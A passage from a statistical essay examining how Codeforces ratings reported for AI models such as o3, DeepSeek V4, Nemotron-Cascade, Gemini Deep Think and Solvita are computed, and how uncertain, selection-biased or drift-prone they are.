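For V4.1-Flash, the September report discloses only the sampling settings and that DeepSeek used an internal Codeforces benchmark. It also lists higher ratings for the two older models, with V4-Pro rising from 3206 to 3348 and the smaller V4-Flash from 3052 to 3289. DeepSeek may have tested updated versions of the models, or changed the contests or the scoring. Adding the same number of points to every rating wouldn't explain the increases, because the gap between the two models shrank from 154 points to 59.

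The newest rating, V4.1-Flash's 3471, is hard to interpret. It is 123 points above V4-Pro's rating in the September report, but V4-Pro's own rating differs by 142 points between the two reports. The 3471 is useful for comparing models within the September report, but it's weaker evidence about where V4.1-Flash would stand among humans.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a much smaller Nvidia model, discloses more. It identifies 40 Division 1 and Division 2 rounds from January to July 2025, allows eight submissions per problem, and subtracts the expected penalty for failed ones. It gives the estimated place and rating for every round, with and without Python.

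Such details are needed to compare models. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng and Dong, 2026) found that the order of submissions, the choice of contests and chance could together move a model's rating by more than 1,100 points.

### Does one curve fit both people and models?

All three methods rely on the Elo formula, which was designed for people. The third also assumes that a problem that is hard for people is equally hard for a model. o3's results can be used to test that assumption.

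At a rating of 2724, the formula gives o3 about a 98% chance of solving a problem rated 2000 and a 4% chance of solving one rated 3300. Yet o3 failed problem B of contest 1943, rated 2000, and solved problem H of contest 1984, rated 3300. It also solved problem G of contest 2002, rated 3400, which the formula gave it a 2% chance of solving.

These examples are less damaging than they look, because o3 attempted many problems. Leaving aside two problems with doubtful ratings, discussed below, 41 were rated 2000 or lower, and the chance of failing at least one was about 10%. Eight were rated from 3200 to 3400, and the chance of solving at least two was about 5%. Both results are somewhat surprising, but a few surprises are to be expected among 102 results. Overall, the formula predicts that a competitor rated 2724 would solve 69 of the problems, close to o3's 73.

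The individual samples are a much harder test. If one curve described o3 well, each problem should give roughly the same rating for a single sample. The last column below shows the rating at which the formula would give o3's actual success rate.

| Problem | Problem rating | Correct samples, out of 1,162 | Implied rating of one sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 D | 1700 | 9 | 860 |
| 1943 B | 2000 | 1 | 770 |
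| 1951 E | 2000 | 1,009 | 2330 |
| 1916 E | 2300 | 6 | 1390 |
| 1916 H1 | 2700 | 1,059 | 3100 |
| 1984 H | 3300 | 138 | 2950 |
| 2002 G | 3400 | 143 | 3060 |

These examples are among the most extreme, but they span more than 2,300 points. Two problems, both rated 2000, had success rates of 87% and 0.1%. A sample was about 16 times as likely to solve the problem rated 3400 as the one rated 1700.

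So a problem's rating is a weak predictor of whether o3 in particular will solve it. This doesn't prove that o3 is more uneven than a person. A strong competitor may also find some hard problems obvious and miss the idea behind an easier one, and nobody can test this by having a human attempt the same problem 1,162 times with no memory of the earlier attempts. The formula's percentages are averages over many people and problems, so they can predict the total number of solved problems fairly well and still be badly wrong about a particular one. But o3's total could change a lot if the next contests contain more of the problems it finds difficult.

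Two of the apparent failures probably come from problem ratings that are too low. Codeforces rates 1909 I at 1900 and 1919 H at 2000, and o3 solved neither in any of its 1,162 samples. Each was the last problem in its contest, after one rated 3500. Organisers usually put the hardest problems at the end, and in the other ten contests the last problem was rated between 2700 and 3500.

The way Codeforces estimates problem ratings may be the explanation. Its 2020 revision was meant to stop counting skipped problems as failures. Few contestants attempt the last problem of a difficult contest, so its estimated rating may depend on those few, who may have been unusually well prepared for it. Checking this would require knowing how many contestants attempted each problem and how many solved it.

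o3's own failures can't settle the matter, because 1943 B shows that it can also fail a problem whose rating looks reasonable. That one was the second problem in its contest, where a rating of 2000 is unremarkable.

Removing the two doubtful problems raises o3's fitted rating from about 2830 to 2885. OpenAI's figure of 2724 wouldn't change, because it depends on o3's places and the human contestants' ratings, not on problem ratings.

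## How uncertain is a rating estimated from a few contests?

*CodeElo* rated each model separately in each of 54 contests. For most models, these ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, so the same model could rate as an expert in one contest and a newbie in the next.

Averaging over contests reduces this error. If the contests are independent, the standard error of the average is

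standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation between contests and n is the number of contests. *Solvita* measures its uncertainty this way. For 54 contests the formula gives 41 to 68 points, and *CodeElo* puts the figure at around 50.

OpenAI's evaluation of o3 used only 12 contests. With the same spread, the rating's standard error would be 87 to 144 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or about 170 to 280 points. Around o3's rating of 2724, the narrower interval runs from about 2550 to 2890 and the wider one from about 2440 to 3000. Both intervals are slightly too narrow if s is also estimated from those 12 contests. The usual correction replaces 1.96 with 2.20, which gives 190 to 320 points to each side.

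I'd treat these figures as a rough guide, because the models *CodeElo* tested were weak. All but two of the 33 had ratings of 710 or lower, and *CodeElo* attributes the spread in ratings to the models' limited ability. A model that solves only one or two problems gains a lot by solving one more. A stronger model's rating might vary less, or it might vary more, because a few places near the top of the standings can make a difference of hundreds of rating points.

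### One problem more or less

A simplified contest shows where much of the spread comes from. Suppose it has seven problems, rated 800, 1200, 1600 and so on up to 3200, and a competitor rated 2000 enters. The Elo formula gives these chances of solving them:

| Problem rating | 800 | 1200 | 1600 | 2000 | 2400 | 2800 | 3200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

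On average the competitor solves 3.5 problems, with a standard deviation of 0.66. Each extra problem solved raises the estimated rating by about 400 points, because the problems' difficulty ratings are about 400 points apart. Luck alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 260 points, even if the competitor's skill never changes and the formula is exactly right.

That is most of the 300 to 500 points seen in real contests. Models' performance is also more uneven than the formula assumes, and contest rank depends on failed attempts as well as solved problems.

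Nearly all the luck comes from the three problems rated 1600, 2000 and 2400. The competitor almost always solves the two easier problems and almost never solves the two harder ones, so we learn very little about their rating from those four.

### One model over 51 contests

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) published results for each of 51 Codeforces rounds held from January to July 2025. They tested two Nvidia models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, and allowed eight attempts per problem.

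The larger model's performance ratings ranged from 938, in a Division 1 round where it solved nothing and finished last of 857, to 2673, in another Division 1 round where it finished 135th of 956. Its ratings averaged about 1930. Their standard deviation was about 355, which is within *CodeElo*'s range even though this model is much stronger than those *CodeElo* tested. The standard error over 51 rounds is again about 50 points, and it would be about 100 over 12 rounds with the same spread.

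The average and the spread depend heavily on the type of round:

| Type of round | Rounds | Average rating | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Division 1 | 6 | 1990 | 630 |
| Divisions 1 and 2 combined | 5 | 2230 | 290 |
| Division 2, including Educational rounds | 29 | 1970 | 310 |
| Division 3 | 9 | 1710 | 10 |
| Division 4 | 2 | 1510 | 10 |

Six Division 1 rounds are too few for a stable average. Leaving out the round in which the model solved nothing raises the average from about 1990 to 2200.

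The model's Division 3 ratings are probably so consistent because the calculation capped them. The model received 1699 for winning one Division 3 round and 1707 for finishing 460th in another. First place earned about 1500 in Division 4 and 2200 in Division 2. Each of these figures is about 100 points above the division's limit for rated entry, which suggests a cap, though Wang and colleagues don't mention one. A cap would make a strong model look more consistent than it is and lower its average rating.

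The choice of rounds raised this model's published rating by about 70 points, although the model solved nothing new. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* lists it at 2004, based on 40 Division 1 and Division 2 rounds from the same months. Removing the 11 Division 3 and Division 4 rounds from the earlier table also leaves 40 rounds, with an average close to 2004.

Testing two models on the same rounds makes them easier to compare. The larger model averaged about 140 points more than the smaller one. If the two had taken unrelated sets of 51 rounds, the standard error of that gap would be about 75 points, and the gap would be hard to distinguish from luck. Because they faced the same problems and often succeeded or failed together, calculating the gap in each round and then averaging gives a standard error of only about 43 points. The gap is more than three times that, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

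Small gaps between ratings are still uninformative. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* gives five systems ratings between 2320 and 2353, all from the 40 rounds. If the gaps between these systems vary from round to round as much as the gap between the two Nvidia models did, each gap has a standard error of nearly 50 points, so the order of the five could easily change with another 40 rounds.

### An average or a running rating?

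*CodeElo* argues that its average over many contests is far more precise than a rating that the site updates after each round. The conclusion is right, but its appendix exaggerates the difference. It models the official update as

new rating = (old rating + performance in the latest contest) / 2

and concludes that the variance of this rating approaches V, the full variance of a single contest. For independent contests, the first section's formula, V × a / (2 − a), gives only V/3 when the latest contest has a weight of 1/2.

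The real Codeforces rule is steadier still, with a weight of about 1/4 and a variance of about V/7. If one contest has a standard deviation of 400 points, the possible ways of calculating a rating compare as follows:

| Rating | Standard error |
| --- | --- |
| Running rating, according to *CodeElo*'s appendix | 400 |
| Running rating that moves halfway, calculated correctly | 231 |
| Running rating under the actual Codeforces rule | 151 |
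| Average of 54 contests | 54 |

The average is about three times as precise as an official rating, rather than about seven times.

Comparisons between a model and a person also have to account for error in the person's rating, which is a running rating. For example, if a person's performances vary by 200 points from round to round, their rating has a standard error of about 76 points. If the model's rating has a standard error of 100 points, the difference between the two has a standard error of √(100² + 76²), or about 126 points. An apparent lead of 100 points would then be weak evidence that the model is better than that person.

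Some contest sites track how much a competitor's results vary. Topcoder's *Algorithm Competition Rating System* stores a volatility figure alongside each rating and uses both to estimate the chance that one person will beat another. It also records how many times the site has rated each person, and it gives new results less weight for people rated above 2000. A volatility figure would be useful for AI models too, because a reader who sees only a model's average of 1930 is unlikely to guess that its results ranged from 938 to 2673.

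### Errors that more contests don't remove

All these standard errors account for luck but not for the effect of the test's settings, which Zheng and Dong tried to measure in February 2026. They collected 79 Codeforces contests from 2025 and kept the 37 in which they could check the solutions to every problem. Most of their 13,691 test cases came from a language model, so some incorrect programs may have passed. In each experiment, they tested OpenAI's o4-mini and four Chinese models on eight contests, two from each division.

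The first experiment changed only the assumed order in which a model submitted its programs. The best case put a correct program first, and the worst case put it after all the failures, which were penalized. The largest difference between the two cases was 394 points, for Qwen3 235B in a single Division 2 round.

That was an extreme case. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average difference was 17 points with three attempts and 70 with nine. There is also a simple remedy, which Wang and colleagues used. If k of N attempts are correct and the order is random, the expected number of failures before the first success is

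(N − k) / (k + 1)

The k correct programs divide the failures into k + 1 groups of equal average size, and the model loses points only for the first group, the failures before the first correct program. With eight attempts, a model is penalized for 3.5 failures on average if one attempt is correct, and for 0.8 if four are. Using this average means the score doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

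In the second experiment, which compared divisions, DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1,122 points. This doesn't mean that switching divisions typically moves a rating by that much. Each average came from only two contests. If results within a division have a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of the same size. The 1,122-point difference is also the largest of 30, since there were five models and six pairs of divisions.

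An upper limit on Division 4 ratings may have affected some of the other differences. Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2 both averaged exactly 1500.5 in Division 4, about what Nvidia's models received for winning Division 4 rounds. Kimi K2 may therefore have won both of its Division 4 rounds and still averaged 888 points less than its 2388.5 in Division 1. DeepSeek v3.1's rating of 948 is too low to be explained by such a limit.

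Zheng and colleagues provide better evidence that the type of contest affects a model's rating, because they fitted ratings directly to problem results. They rated o4-mini-high at 2235 in Educational rounds, which favour textbook techniques, and at 1840 in rounds that combined Divisions 1 and 2. The average rating of ten models was 1456 in Division 3 rounds and 1111 in the combined rounds. A developer could plausibly raise a model's rating by a few hundred points by choosing only the rounds that suited it.

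In their third experiment, Zheng and Dong ran each model three times on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832, 1503 and 1483, a range of 349 points. Kimi K2's three averages were within 29 points of one another. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved a single problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating by 1348 points.

Repeating the test on the same contests reduces this random variation between runs, but not the luck of which problems the contests contain. Suppose the choice of contest contributes a standard deviation of 300 points per contest and the model's randomness contributes 200. One run on 12 contests then gives a standard error of 104. Ten runs on the same contests reduce it only to 89, while one run on 24 contests reduces it to 74. DeepSeek averaged over many possible draws for V4-Pro, which reduces the effect of the model's randomness,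 but the rating still depends on the 14 contests DeepSeek chose.

Adding contests narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove bias in the test setting, so the interval of a biased test becomes less likely to contain the correct rating. Suppose a test makes a model's rating 200 points too high, the lower end of Zheng and colleagues' estimate for the effect of ignoring typing time. With 12 contests and a standard error of 100, the 95% interval would contain the correct rating only about 48% of the time. With 48 contests, the standard error would fall to 50 and the interval would contain the correct rating about 2% of the time.

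Zheng and Dong note that DeepSeek-R1's developer first reported a rating of 2029, then 1530 for the same version of the model. If each rating had a standard error of 100 points, the difference would have a standard error of 141. The reported difference of 499 is about 3.5 times that, so luck alone probably doesn't explain it. A change in the contests or settings seems more likely, but Zheng and Dong don't identify which.

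Contests may not be independent either. Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high's rating fell from a peak above 2300 to around 1900 in more recent rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by nearly 600 points. They suggest that organisers may have started choosing problems that are hard for models, to discourage cheating. Whatever the cause, contests from the same few months can all be unusually hard or unusually easy for a model.

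Even a weak correlation between contests makes a rating much less certain. With a standard deviation of 350 points, 54 independent contests give a standard error of 48, but a correlation of just 0.1 between every pair of contests raises it to about 120. *CodeElo*'s figure of around 50 is therefore too low if the rating is meant to apply beyond the six months it tested.

### The precision of a rating fitted to problems

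A rating fitted directly to solved and failed problems has a different standard error, which follows from the Elo formula. Let pᵢ be the chance that a competitor rated *r* solves problem *i*, and let yᵢ be 1 if the competitor solves it and 0 if not. Let c = ln 10 / 400 ≈ 0.00576.

1. When *r* rises by one point, pᵢ rises by about c × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).
2. The slope of the log-likelihood is c × Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ), which is zero at the best-fitting rating.
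3. As *r* rises, this slope falls at a rate of c² × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A faster fall means a sharper peak, so fewer other ratings fit the results almost as well.
4. The standard error is approximately one divided by the square root of that rate:

standard error = 1 / √(c² × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

The product pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is largest, at 1/4, when pᵢ is 50%, so the standard error for n problems is at least 347/√n. For the 102 problems in the o3 evaluation, this minimum is 34 points, which would require o3 to have a 50% chance of solving every problem. The actual standard error is larger because a real contest contains many problems that are much too easy or too hard.

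Easy problems add very little:

| Problem rating relative to the competitor's | Chance of solving it | p(1 − p) | Problems needed for a standard error of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% | 0.25 | 48 |
| 200 points lower | 76% | 0.18 | 66 |
| 400 points lower | 91% | 0.083 | 146 |
| 600 points lower | 97% | 0.030 | 406 |
| 800 points lower | 99% | 0.0098 | 1,230 |
| 1,200 points lower | 99.9% | 0.0010 | 12,100 |

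For a model rated 3200, one problem rated 3200 provides about as much information about the model's rating as 250 problems rated 2000. So a developer can add hundreds of easy problems to a benchmark and make it look more thorough without learning much more about a strong model's rating.

Zheng and colleagues calculate the standard error from the curvature in the same way, but include the prior, which adds 1/σ² to the quantity under the square root. A prior with a spread σ of 500 points adds about as much information as half a well-matched problem, which is negligible when there are dozens of such problems.

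This standard error is reliable only to the extent that the Elo formula describes the model's results. The previous section showed that o3 sometimes failed easy problems and solved very hard ones, and that some problem ratings look wrong. Errors in individual problem ratings partly cancel out over a large test, but not if they shift the ratings of all the hardest problems in the same direction.

### When a model solves almost everything

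If a model solves nearly every problem, the number of failures determines the precision. When p is close to 1, p(1 − p) is close to 1 − p, the chance of failure. The sum in the formula is then roughly the expected number of failures, f, and

standard error ≈ 174 / √f

If a model fails 25 problems, its rating has a standard error of about 35 points, whether it attempted 500 problems or 1,000. With four failures the standard error is about 87, and with one it is about 174. With only one failure, the formula for the standard error is unreliable, because it gives a symmetrical interval and the true uncertainty extends much further upward.

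If the model solves every problem, the likelihood has no maximum, and only the prior keeps the fitted rating finite. A perfect score still supports a lower limit on the rating, but no upper limit. Someone rated 3183 would solve ten out of ten problems rated 3000 about 5% of the time, and anyone with a lower rating would do so less often, so after that result we can be 95% confident that the model's rating is above about 3180.

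*OpenDeepThink* comes close to this situation. In its method, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes 20 programs for a problem, compares them in pairs, revises the better ones and submits the program it ranks highest. The method solved 70 of 73 Codeforces problems (96%) rated roughly 2000 to 3100, which gave it a rating of 3256 with a 95% interval from 3049 to 3655.

The interval comes from a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the test with different problems. *OpenDeepThink* drew 73 problems at random from the original 73, allowing repeats, and fitted a rating to the results. It did this 1,000 times and reported the range of the middle 95% of ratings. This method accounts for chance in the choice of problems better than the curvature formula does. It also allows the interval to be lopsided, and here it extends 207 points below the estimate and 399 above.

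The bootstrap only reuses observed results, and the model failed just three of the 73 problems. The chance that a new draw leaves out all three is (70/73)⁷³, or about 5%. In those draws the model has a perfect score, and only the prior keeps its estimated rating finite. These draws produce the highest ratings, and the interval excludes only the top 2.5%, so its upper end falls among them and depends on the prior. I estimate that doubling the prior's spread from 500 to 1,000 points would move the upper end from 3655 to about 3850 with the same results.

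The rating estimate for a weaker system on the same 73 problems was more precise. A single program from Gemini 3.1 Pro, without the comparisons and revisions, solved 80% of the problems on average. Its rating was 2851, with an interval from 2716 to 2974, which is 258 points wide compared with 606 for the full method. Both the 20 samples per problem and the larger number of failures helped narrow the interval.

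The improvement is convincing because the two intervals don't overlap, but the test can't show how far above 3049 the stronger system is. More problems like the 70 it solved would hardly reduce that uncertainty. Adding 50 problems rated about 3250 would reduce the standard error from roughly 110 points to 45, if their ratings were accurate. Codeforces would have to estimate those ratings from the results of the few people who can solve such problems.

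## What can a rating say when only a handful of humans are near it?

In February 2026 Google released an upgraded version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models, with a Codeforces rating of 3455. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* calls the figure "staggering". Only a few people have a higher rating, so it is hard to interpret with so few people to compare the model with.

Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a test drawn from all the Codeforces contests from April to October 2025. It used only the 222 problems rated above 1500 by clist.by, a separate site that tracks programming contests. The model had a single attempt, and Google computed the rating itself. The document gives no formula for turning the results into a rating, no error range and no sign that the model entered a live contest.

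The single attempt makes Google's test stricter than OpenAI's test of o3, which allowed ten submissions per problem, chosen from 1,162 candidates. But Google's test left out the easiest problems, so it would miss any failures on them. The Elo formula gives someone rated 3455 about a 1 in 77,000 chance of failing a problem rated 1500, but o3 sometimes failed problems that, according to the formula, it should almost always have solved.

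### From 3455 to a place on the list

The number of people ahead of the model depends on the day. Codeforces listed eight people rated above 3455 on 23 April 2026, six on 26 April, and seven in a later list. A dash in the table means the person was outside the top ten.

| Competitor | 23 April | 26 April | Later list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benq | 3792 | 3792 | 3792 |
| VivaciousAubergine | 3647 | 3647 | 3647 |
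| Kevin114514 | 3603 | 3603 | 3574 |
| jiangly | 3583 | 3583 | 3631 |
| turmax | 3559 | – | 3378 |
| tourist (Korotkevich) | 3541 | 3470 | 3428 |
| strapple | 3515 | 3515 | 3515 |
| ksun48 | 3461 | – | – |
| Radewoosh | – | 3415 | 3461 |
| maroonrk | – | – | 3521 |

Benq is 337 points above the model. By the Elo formula, a competitor rated 3455 would place above Benq in about 13% of contests.

That assumes 3455 is exactly right. An error of 200 points either way would be unremarkable for a rating based on a dozen contests, and it would change the model's position considerably:

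| True rating | Place on 23 April | Place on 26 April | Chance of placing above Benq |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3655 | 2nd | 2nd | 31% |
| 3555 | 6th | 5th | 20% |
| 3455 | 9th | 7th | 13% |
| 3355 | Below 10th | Below 10th | 7% |
| 3255 | Below 10th | Below 10th | 4% |

*DeepSeek-V4* put a rating of 3206 in 23rd place among humans, so 3255 would be between 11th and 23rd. The model's rank could therefore be anywhere from second in the world, behind Benq, to perhaps twentieth.

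The same 200-point error covers far more people in the middle of the scale. In *CodeElo*'s table of human ratings from November 2024, the median is 1073, and going 200 points either way covers about the 36th percentile to the 65th, or nearly 30% of all users. The same range around 3455 covers only about twenty people. Google's figure is therefore good evidence that the model belongs in the top 0.1% of competitors, but little evidence of where it ranks among the best twenty.

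### Few of the best people enter any one round

Between 23 and 26 April, Codeforces held a round that combined Divisions 1 and 2. Seven of the ten people on the first list had unchanged ratings afterwards, so probably no more than three of the ten took part. The ratings of Benq, VivaciousAubergine and strapple are unchanged across all three lists, which suggests that they entered no rated rounds in that period.

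An AI model in that round would not have competed against Benq. Its result would have been linked to Benq's rating only through people who had competed against Benq earlier. The 13% is a prediction about a matchup that may rarely happen.

Rating a model by the problems it solves doesn't avoid this difficulty, because the ratings of the hardest problems depend on the same few people. Suppose four people rated 3500 attempt a problem and two solve it. The best estimate of the problem's rating is 3500, but by the formula in the previous section its standard error is 347/√4, or about 174 points. Thousands of weaker contestants also failed the problem, but their results add little to the estimate because they would have failed whether the problem's true rating was 3300 or 3700.

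### Placing above one rival and finishing first

We need a model of the whole field to estimate a competitor's chance of finishing first, not just of placing above Benq. The Plackett–Luce model is a natural choice because it gives the same probabilities as the Elo formula for two competitors.

It works like a lottery. Each competitor holds tickets in proportion to 10^(rating/400), so 400 extra points mean ten times as many. The first ticket drawn decides first place. Its holder then leaves the lottery, the next ticket decides second place, and so on. For competitor A,

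P(A finishes first) = 10^(rating of A / 400) / Σ 10^(rating of each competitor / 400)

where the sum includes A.

A competitor facing ten rivals with the same rating as its own has an even chance of beating each one, but only a 1 in 11 chance (9%) of finishing first. To finish first half the time, it needs 10-to-1 odds against each rival, which takes a lead of 400 points. Against fifty equally rated rivals, it needs a lead of 680 points.

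The gap between the two kinds of claim is also large on the actual list. Against the ten people listed on 23 April, a competitor rated 3455 would finish first about 4% of the time. A competitor would need a rating of 3792 for an even chance against Benq alone, about 3990 for an even chance of beating all ten, and about 4500 to beat all ten 95% of the time.

If Korotkevich, turmax and ksun48 are the only people from the list who enter, the same competitor rated 3455 has an 18% chance of finishing ahead of all three. So the chance of winning can quadruple depending on who enters. Both estimates would be lower if they included weaker entrants.

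The lottery is only an approximation. Another reasonable model draws each competitor's performance from a bell curve centered on their skill. If we set the curve's width so that a 400-point lead still means a 91% chance of beating one rival, an even chance of beating ten equal rivals requires a lead of about 325 points instead of 400. The conclusion still holds, but the exact lead depends on the model.

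### What rating does a winner get?

Now suppose that an AI model does finish first. Its performance rating depends heavily on a choice that has nothing to do with how well it did. Developers find the rating *r* at which the expected number of people ahead of the model matches the result, but they count a first place in different ways:

| Expected number of people ahead of a winner | 10 rivals rated 3600 | 50 rivals rated 3600 |
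| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, as in *CodeElo* | 3982 | 4276 |
| 1/2 | 4112 | 4398 |
| 0, by the standard definition | Infinite | Infinite |

For *n* equal rivals rated R, *CodeElo*'s equation gives a winner

r = R + 400 × log₁₀(n − 1)

With ten rivals, the winner is rated 382 points above them, because the logarithm of 9 is 0.954. The standard definition gives the same rating to the runner-up. Treating a win as if half a person had finished ahead of the winner is a compromise between the two definitions.

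None of these numbers measures how far above 3600 the winner is, because no other contestant was good enough to show that. An OpenAI model beat all 12 finalists at AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*. The standings alone would have been consistent with a rating 417 points above the finalists or any higher rating.

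A win supports only a modest lower limit on the winner's rating. In the Plackett–Luce model, someone rated 3489 would finish ahead of all ten rivals rated 3600 about 5% of the time. So one win against such a field gives 95% confidence only that the winner's rating is above about 3490, which is lower than the ratings of the rivals it beat.

### High ratings from weak fields

A model can get a very high rating without facing any strong competitors. Under *CodeElo*'s equation, a model that beats 1,000 people rated 2100 gets a rating of 3300, which is 300 points above the minimum for a legendary grandmaster. Doubling the number of rivals adds about 120 points, so beating 10,000 such people would give a rating of 3700.

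Real Division 2 fields are large enough for this to matter. One user's contest history on Codeforces includes a 14,717th place in a Division 2 round in December 2025. Most people in these rounds have ratings far below the limit of 2100, so consider a made-up field of 14,000: 500 people rated 2000, 1,500 rated 1800, 3,000 rated 1500 and 9,000 rated 1000. Under the standard definition, the places near the top correspond to these ratings:

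| Place | Performance rating |
| --- | --- |
| 1st | Infinite |
| 2nd | 3230 |
| 3rd | 3110 |
| 5th | 2990 |
| 10th | 2850 |
| 20th | 2720 |

Someone can therefore perform at about the level of a legendary grandmaster by finishing fifth, behind four people rated 2000 or lower. This could be correct, because a few of the 14,000 might well have an exceptional day and beat a real legendary grandmaster. But the calculation relies on knowing how often someone rated 2000 places above someone rated 3000, which is about once in 300 contests according to the Elo formula.

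Small errors in such rare chances have large effects when thousands of people are involved. The Elo formula and the bell-curve model are nearly indistinguishable at ordinary gaps but very different at large ones:

| Rating gap | Chance that the weaker person places higher, Elo formula | Same chance, bell curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 24% | 25% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 800 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 0.003% |

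If first place is still counted as in *CodeElo*, a contestant who beats 1,000 people rated 2100 gets a rating of about 3030 under the bell curve instead of 3300. The choice of curve changes the rating by 270 points, even though it would take a great many contests between closely matched people to tell the two curves apart.

Neither curve shows whether upsets happen one at a time or several in the same round. Suppose that, on average, one of the 1,000 people places above our competitor. The competitor might come second in every round, or might win 49 rounds out of 50 and finish behind fifty people in the other. The average place is 2 in both cases, but the competitor is far more likely to win a given round in the second case. Top competitors can have very bad rounds. By 26 April turmax had dropped from 3559 to below the tenth-placed rating of 3376, a loss of at least 183 points, probably in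 a single round.

### Does the Elo formula hold for large gaps?

The best available evidence comes from comparing a model's ratings in different fields. The large gap between o1-mini's ratings, mentioned earlier, was not an exception in *CodeElo*'s tests:

| Model | Divisions 1 and 2 combined | Division 2 | Division 3 | Division 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 1197 | 1541 | 1906 | 1792 |
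| QwQ-32B-Preview | 1071 | 1169 | 1566 | 1700 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 430 | 616 | 1092 | 1124 |

There were 8 combined rounds and 10 Division 3 rounds. With a standard deviation of 400 points between contests, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 190. The gaps of 495 to 709 points in the table are too large and consistent for luck to be a good explanation.

They don't show that the Elo curve is the cause, though. *CodeElo*'s generous treatment of time may explain part of them, and these models were much weaker than the ones now rated above 3000.

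For humans, this can be tested more directly by using Codeforces' published standings and ratings to count how often people place above rivals rated 800 or 1,200 points higher. A single round with 20 people above 3000 and 5,000 people below 2200 contains 100,000 pairs more than 800 points apart. The result might still not apply to AI models, which can fail for different reasons. A human grandmaster who loses to someone rated 2000 may have started late or got stuck on a bug, while a model may be missing the one idea that an easy problem needs.

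### Solvita's legendary grandmasters

*Solvita*, the programming agent described earlier, illustrates these cautions. It uses a language model to plan a solution, write it, build tests and then try to break the program. With each of three models (GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), *Solvita* reports an average rating of at least 3000 over 12 rounds, some in Division 2 and some combining Divisions 1 and 2. Without the agent, the same models averaged 2700 to 2850.

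In the made-up Division 2 field, an average of 3000 corresponds to finishing about fifth, and 2700 to 2850 corresponds to finishing about 22nd to 10th. The agent probably helps, since all three models improved under the same rules. But calling the result "legendary grandmaster" requires extrapolating about 900 points beyond the strongest people who can enter Division 2 for rating. The combined rounds are better evidence because some competitors there are rated near 3000 or above.

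First places make the average even harder to interpret. *Solvita* uses the standard definition, but its program searches only within a fixed range, for example −500 to 5000. With that range, a win counts as 5000. In the made-up field, winning one round instead of coming second would raise a 12-round average by about 150 points, but by only about 65 if the search stopped at 4000.

The 网易 news headline *竞赛编程Agent进入全球前十！南大、清华新模型CF rating超3500* (2026) puts a contest-programming agent from Nanjing and Tsinghua universities in the world's top ten, with a rating above 3500. The agent is probably Solvita, since most of Solvita's developers are at those two universities. A rating of 3500 would have been in the top ten that spring. But second place in the made-up Division 2 field is worth only 3230, so any higher average has to include wins, and how much a win counts depends on the upper end of the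 search range. Ten second places and two wins counted as 5000 each would average about 3520.

*Solvita* also ranks everyone by the number of problems solved and then by time penalty. Codeforces normally scores these rounds by points, with harder problems worth more, so the agent's official place could have been different.

More seriously, the models may have seen the problems before, and even a strong field of contestants couldn't correct for that. *Solvita* used rounds 952 to 963, and Codeforces dates round 960 to 20 July 2024. All three models came out in 2026, yet *Solvita* describes the rounds as later than their training data. It also chose rounds with published official solution explanations, which could well have been in that data.

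### The top of a list is partly luck

The person with the highest rating on a list tends to be lucky as well as good. If ten people all have a true rating of 3500, and each listed rating has a standard error of 76 points, the highest listed rating will on average be about 117 points too high, or around 3617. Choosing the largest rating creates this error even when each individual rating is unbiased.

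Further rounds would gradually correct it. Since the latest round has a weight of about a quarter, the leader in this example would lose an average of about 29 points in the next one. In the April round, the ratings of three people in the top ten seem to have changed, and all three lost points. This is what we should expect, though three people are too few to prove anything.

A leader whose rating is too high keeps the extra points if they stop competing. This may have happened with Benq, whose rating stayed at 3792 between the lists. If Benq's true rating were 3700, someone rated 3455 would place above Benq in about 20% of contests instead of 13%.

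The same effect can inflate AI models' ratings. Suppose a model's own randomness changes its performance by 200 points from contest to contest. Its average over 12 contests then varies by about 58 points between runs, and a developer who reports the best of five runs will overstate the model's performance by about 67 points. Google's model made a single attempt at each problem, which at least rules out choosing the best of several attempts.

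Comparing companies adds another round of selection, because a news story about the record-holder reports the highest published rating. If ten companies have equally good models and each tests its own with a standard error of 100 points, that rating will be about 154 points too high on average.

Peak ratings overstate skill even more, because they come from the luckiest moment of a whole career. Over a hundred rounds, someone with constant skill and a standard error of 76 points would reach a peak roughly 180 points above their true rating. Korotkevich passed 4000 in 2024 but had 3428 on the latest of the 2026 lists, a fall of more than 570 points. Luck could explain part of that fall, but his skill, or that of the competitors rated near him, has probably changed as well.

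## Does the same rating mean the same skill in different years?

Korotkevich's fall from above 4000 could have been caused by a change in the rating scale, as well as by luck or a change in skill. *Drift* is a change over time in the skill that a given rating stands for. A rating of 3400 comes to stand for less skill if ratings inflate, or more if they deflate.

According to *An Elo-based Rating System for Topcoder Single Round Matches* (2019), a defining requirement of Elo's system is that the same rating should mean the same proficiency over time. The Elo formula can't ensure this, because it uses only the differences between ratings.

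Suppose two equally skilled people got their ratings in different years, and the scale drifted by 100 points in between. Each would have a 50% chance of beating the other, but their ratings would give the higher-rated person a 64% chance, or 76% if the drift were 200 points. A drift of 100 points is about as large as the standard error of a rating based on 12 contests, but adding more contests from the same year doesn't reduce the drift.

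### How points enter and leave the pool

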